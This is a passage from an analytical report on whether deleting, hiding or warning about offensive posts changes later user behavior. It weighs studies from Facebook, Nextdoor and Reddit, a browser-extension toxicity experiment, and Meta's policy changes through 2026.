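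These results support the notice explanation, since Nextdoor hid content without telling its authors and behavior stayed the same. They don't prove it, because neither trial tested hiding with notice. The trials also differed from the Facebook study because Nextdoor randomized readers, not authors. It hid an offensive comment from readers in one group but not the other, regardless of its author's group. The trials therefore measured what happens when people see less offensive content, and they provide little evidence about people whose own comments disappear.

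Offensive content was also rare on Nextdoor. In the second trial, only about one in 1,700 of the posts that unfiltered members viewed was offensive, so even a 95% cut barely changed what people saw. Members wrote even less of it, averaging about 0.002 offensive comments each. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect effects of 0.02 standard deviations, but that equals roughly half the average number of offensive comments per member, so they could have missed a fairly large reduction.

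Facebook could test the notice explanation by hiding borderline comments as usual and telling a random half of the commenters that their comments were hidden. This would avoid the main ethical objection to a randomized experiment on deletion, which is that it would leave extra threats in view. The test would probably have to run outside the European Union, where, as Grüning and Katsaros point out, the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to notify authors when demoting their content.

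### Evidence from Reddit

On the Reddit community ChangeMyView, moderators usually reply to a removed comment with the reason and instructions for an appeal. They took more than two hours to act in about 40% of cases, and some people kept commenting in the meantime, unaware that a comment of theirs would be removed. Srinivasan and colleagues used this delay to separate the effect of removal from the effect of people calming down.

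The researchers compared each person's last comment before the removal with their first one after it. The person had already written the offending comment at both points, so only the removal and the passage of time could explain a change. To account for time, the researchers matched each person with someone whose comment was removed slightly later, and measured how the second person's behavior changed over the same interval. Rule-breaking fell after removals, but the comparison group showed no similar fall.

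This is good evidence that removal by a human moderator can improve behavior, at least in the next comment. But the moderator's explanation normally comes with the removal, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

*Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a more recent study by Guohou Shan of Northeastern University and Liangfei Qiu of the University of Florida, who analyzed more than 99,000 posts by about 10,000 Reddit users. Users whose posts moderators removed tended to break fewer rules later, and the association was stronger when they received an explanation or guidelines. This supports the notice explanation more directly than the Nextdoor trials do. However, the explanations may not have caused the difference, because moderators may mainly give them to users who seem willing to listen, or communities that give them may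 be better run in other ways.

Zhou and colleagues found that Reddit users complied more after a removal by a bot than after one by a human moderator. On a scale from 0 to 1, their compliance was 0.045 higher than after a removal by an individual moderator, and 0.078 higher than after one by a shared moderator-team account. The researchers suggest that people take an automated decision less personally. If so, people may not resent a warning more when it comes from software.

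The data don't fully support that interpretation. The study is observational, and the researchers counted an account as a bot if its username contained "bot" or "auto". More than half of the bots' messages concerned account problems, such as a new account or too few points from other users, and well under 1% concerned harmful or illegal content. The bots' advantage appeared in every category and was larger for harmful content, so the mix of cases doesn't fully explain it. But bots may catch clearer violations, which could be easier for users to accept. The study gives no sign that automation makes people less willing to comply.

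### Why other people in the thread broke fewer rules

Other people in short threads also broke the rules less often, which a warning to one person does not obviously explain. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues connect this result to research suggesting that incivility is contagious, though they acknowledge that other studies found no such spread. If people copy the tone of what they read, removing a threat could keep the conversation civil.

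A simpler possibility is that a deleted comment draws no replies. Someone who sees a threat may answer with another one, and deletion prevents that exchange even if nobody's standards of behavior change. The researchers could distinguish the two explanations by comparing replies to the selected comment with comments elsewhere in the thread, but they do not report this comparison. If rule-breaking fell only among the replies, imitation would not be needed to explain the drop.

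Both explanations depend on people seeing the comments, but Facebook had normally already hidden those that fell just short of deletion, so few people could have copied or answered them. Hiding also had no detectable effect in short threads, even though it removes most of a comment's audience. Perhaps the people who switch to "All comments" are unusually keen to argue, or comments near the lower threshold are too mild to provoke anyone.

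The warning may partly explain this too. A warned commenter, like a suspended one, might drop out of the argument and leave other people with less to reply to.

The best evidence that seeing toxic content affects what people write comes from an experiment that did not need a platform's cooperation. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a desktop browser extension. The extension recorded what everyone saw for two weeks, then hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. The average toxicity of what that group wrote fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, with no significant change on YouTube.

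The extension did not hide anything the participants wrote themselves, and nobody warned them about their behavior, so the improvement must have come from the change in what they saw. The paper interprets this as contagion, in which people imitate the toxicity they see. But people also can't reply to a toxic post they never see, and replies to such posts are probably harsher than average. The experiment does not separate imitation from lost replies any better than the Facebook study does.

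Its results also seem to conflict with those from Nextdoor. One likely reason is that the extension hid about 7% of the content the platforms would have shown, a far larger share than Nextdoor's filter hid. The participants were also heavy social media users, while Nextdoor's members were writing to neighbors under their own names.

Fewer hostile replies seem the more likely explanation for the Facebook result, either because people had no threat to answer or because the warned commenter stopped arguing. Imitation may have contributed, but none of these studies isolates its effect.

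### What platforms can do with the findings

Platforms usually judge a moderation classifier by its precision, the share of flagged comments that break the rules, and its recall, the share of rule-breaking comments that it flags. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that platforms should also measure how people behave after moderation. Two equally accurate systems could still have different effects if one warns people and the other acts silently.

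In a statement presenting his own research, Horta Ribeiro says the study broadened the measures Facebook uses to judge moderation and led the company to consider effects such as later rule-breaking. He does not name any decision that Facebook made differently as a result, though he does for his earlier work on moderation in Facebook groups.

A platform that adopts this measure should not rely on its own count of interventions, because the count would also fall if the platform enforced its rules less. It should also track participation. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that safety need not reduce engagement, and Grüning and Katsaros found no loss of engagement on Nextdoor. In the browser experiment, by contrast, people spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer ads there. In *A statistical framework for analyzing the effects of content moderation and toxicity*, Bronner and Dimmery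 propose a way to separate the effect of toxic comments on later discussion from the loss of participation caused by moderation itself. Their method requires data on both published and rejected comments, which they obtained from a large Swiss news site.

The most practical lesson is to tell people when a platform hides their comments. The evidence for this is incomplete, but notices are easy to send. They would also let people challenge mistakes, but they could help some users evade the classifier. The wording may matter too. Zhou and colleagues found that longer, more elaborate explanations were associated with more continued rule-breaking after serious violations, so a short notice may be better for threats.

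Preventing exposure is a stronger reason to act early than changing behavior. Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* describes a study of 2.6 million posts by news and entertainment pages in summer 2023. Posts typically received half of their engagement within three hours, and removal prevented only 24% to 30% of the removed posts' predicted engagement. The researchers checked English-language pages every six hours, so they probably missed posts that Facebook removed immediately. Most of the removed posts were spam, so the figures are at best a rough guide for threatening comments.

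A platform can also step in before a user posts. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, tested a Reddit feature that checks drafts against rules set by a community's moderators. The feature can show the writer a message or block the post until they fix the problem. For example, it can require a title to end with a question mark.

The experiment randomly assigned 97,616 users in 33 communities to write with or without this guidance. Users with guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts were still up after 72 hours. Reddit's automatic moderation tool removed 35% fewer of their posts, and other users reported 9% fewer. Users' other activity in the communities did not change significantly.

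This kind of guidance suits rules that users break by accident. The tested version relied on keywords and text patterns, which can't reliably distinguish threats from jokes. The paper suggests that future versions could use classifiers. But instant feedback on threats would let a determined user keep rewording a draft until it passed.

### What Meta has changed since 2022

Facebook relaxed its penalties in February 2023, a few months after the study period. Bickert (2023) announced in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* that restrictions on posting would typically begin at the seventh violation, after several warnings and explanations. Facebook would keep removing rule-breaking content and imposing immediate penalties for some serious violations, such as those involving terrorism or child exploitation.

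The reform covers violence and incitement, which is not on Bickert's list of exceptions. One of the announcement's examples is a user who jokes "I'm on my way to kidnap you" to a friend before taking them to dinner. The 2022 estimates for repeat offenders therefore reflect a penalty, the 24-hour suspension after a second recent violation, that Facebook has since largely dropped.

The estimates for first-time offenders are more likely to carry over, because a first violation brought only a warning both before and after the reform. But the threat of suspension is now weaker, so the effect should have shrunk if people improved in 2022 because they feared it, and lasted if they improved because they learned what the rules prohibited. Meta could find out by repeating the analysis with data from after the reform.

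Bickert reports that nearly 80% of users with few strikes (recorded violations) did not break the rules again within 60 days, and concludes that most people respond well to a warning and explanation. The figure cannot establish this without a comparison group, because many of those users might not have reoffended even without a warning.

Meta has also changed its warnings. *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Fourth Quarter 2022* (2023) announced that the company now tells users worldwide whether a person or an automated system removed their content. More recently, Meta has let people who violate an eligible policy for the first time clear the warning from their record by completing a short educational exercise. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* reports a survey in which over 44% of Instagram respondents said they had not known the rule, while over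 36% said Meta had misunderstood their post. People facing a penalty have an obvious reason to give such answers, but those who said they had not known the rule might well benefit from an explanation.

Meta made a larger change to automated moderation in January 2025. It decided to focus proactive enforcement on illegal and high-severity violations and to rely more on user reports for other violations, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*. The 2022 estimates concern ambiguous remarks near the study's thresholds, which might not count as high-severity, though an explicit death threat presumably would.

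According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the company has cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began this effort. Fewer mistakes could make warnings more effective, because people would have less reason to think the warnings are unfair. But if Meta reduced mistakes partly by deleting fewer borderline comments, the comments it still deletes are probably more extreme than those in the study.

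Critics say the change has led to more threats. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found a sharp rise in threats against US lawmakers. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* adds that the researchers also blamed greater exposure to political content. Outsiders would find more threats if Meta simply removed fewer, so the increase does not show that people now write more of them. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not rise during 2025, which does not address threats of violence.

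Meta's enforcement figures up to the second quarter of 2026 show steady prevalence in most areas, except that adult nudity and sexual activity fell on Facebook, and violent and graphic content rose. Meta did not list violence and incitement, a separate category, as an exception, so it apparently found no marked change in how often people saw that content. These figures cannot show whether deletion still changes anyone's behavior.

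Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* says the company has begun deploying more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. A new system may score the same comment differently, so the comments near its thresholds may not resemble those from 2022. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that Meta blamed faults in its systems for restrictions on the Brazilian president's campaign, a US protest coalition and a Florida Senate candidate. These three prominent cases can't be used to estimate the error rate for ordinary comments, but people warned by mistake have no rule-breaking to correct and may trust the next warning less.
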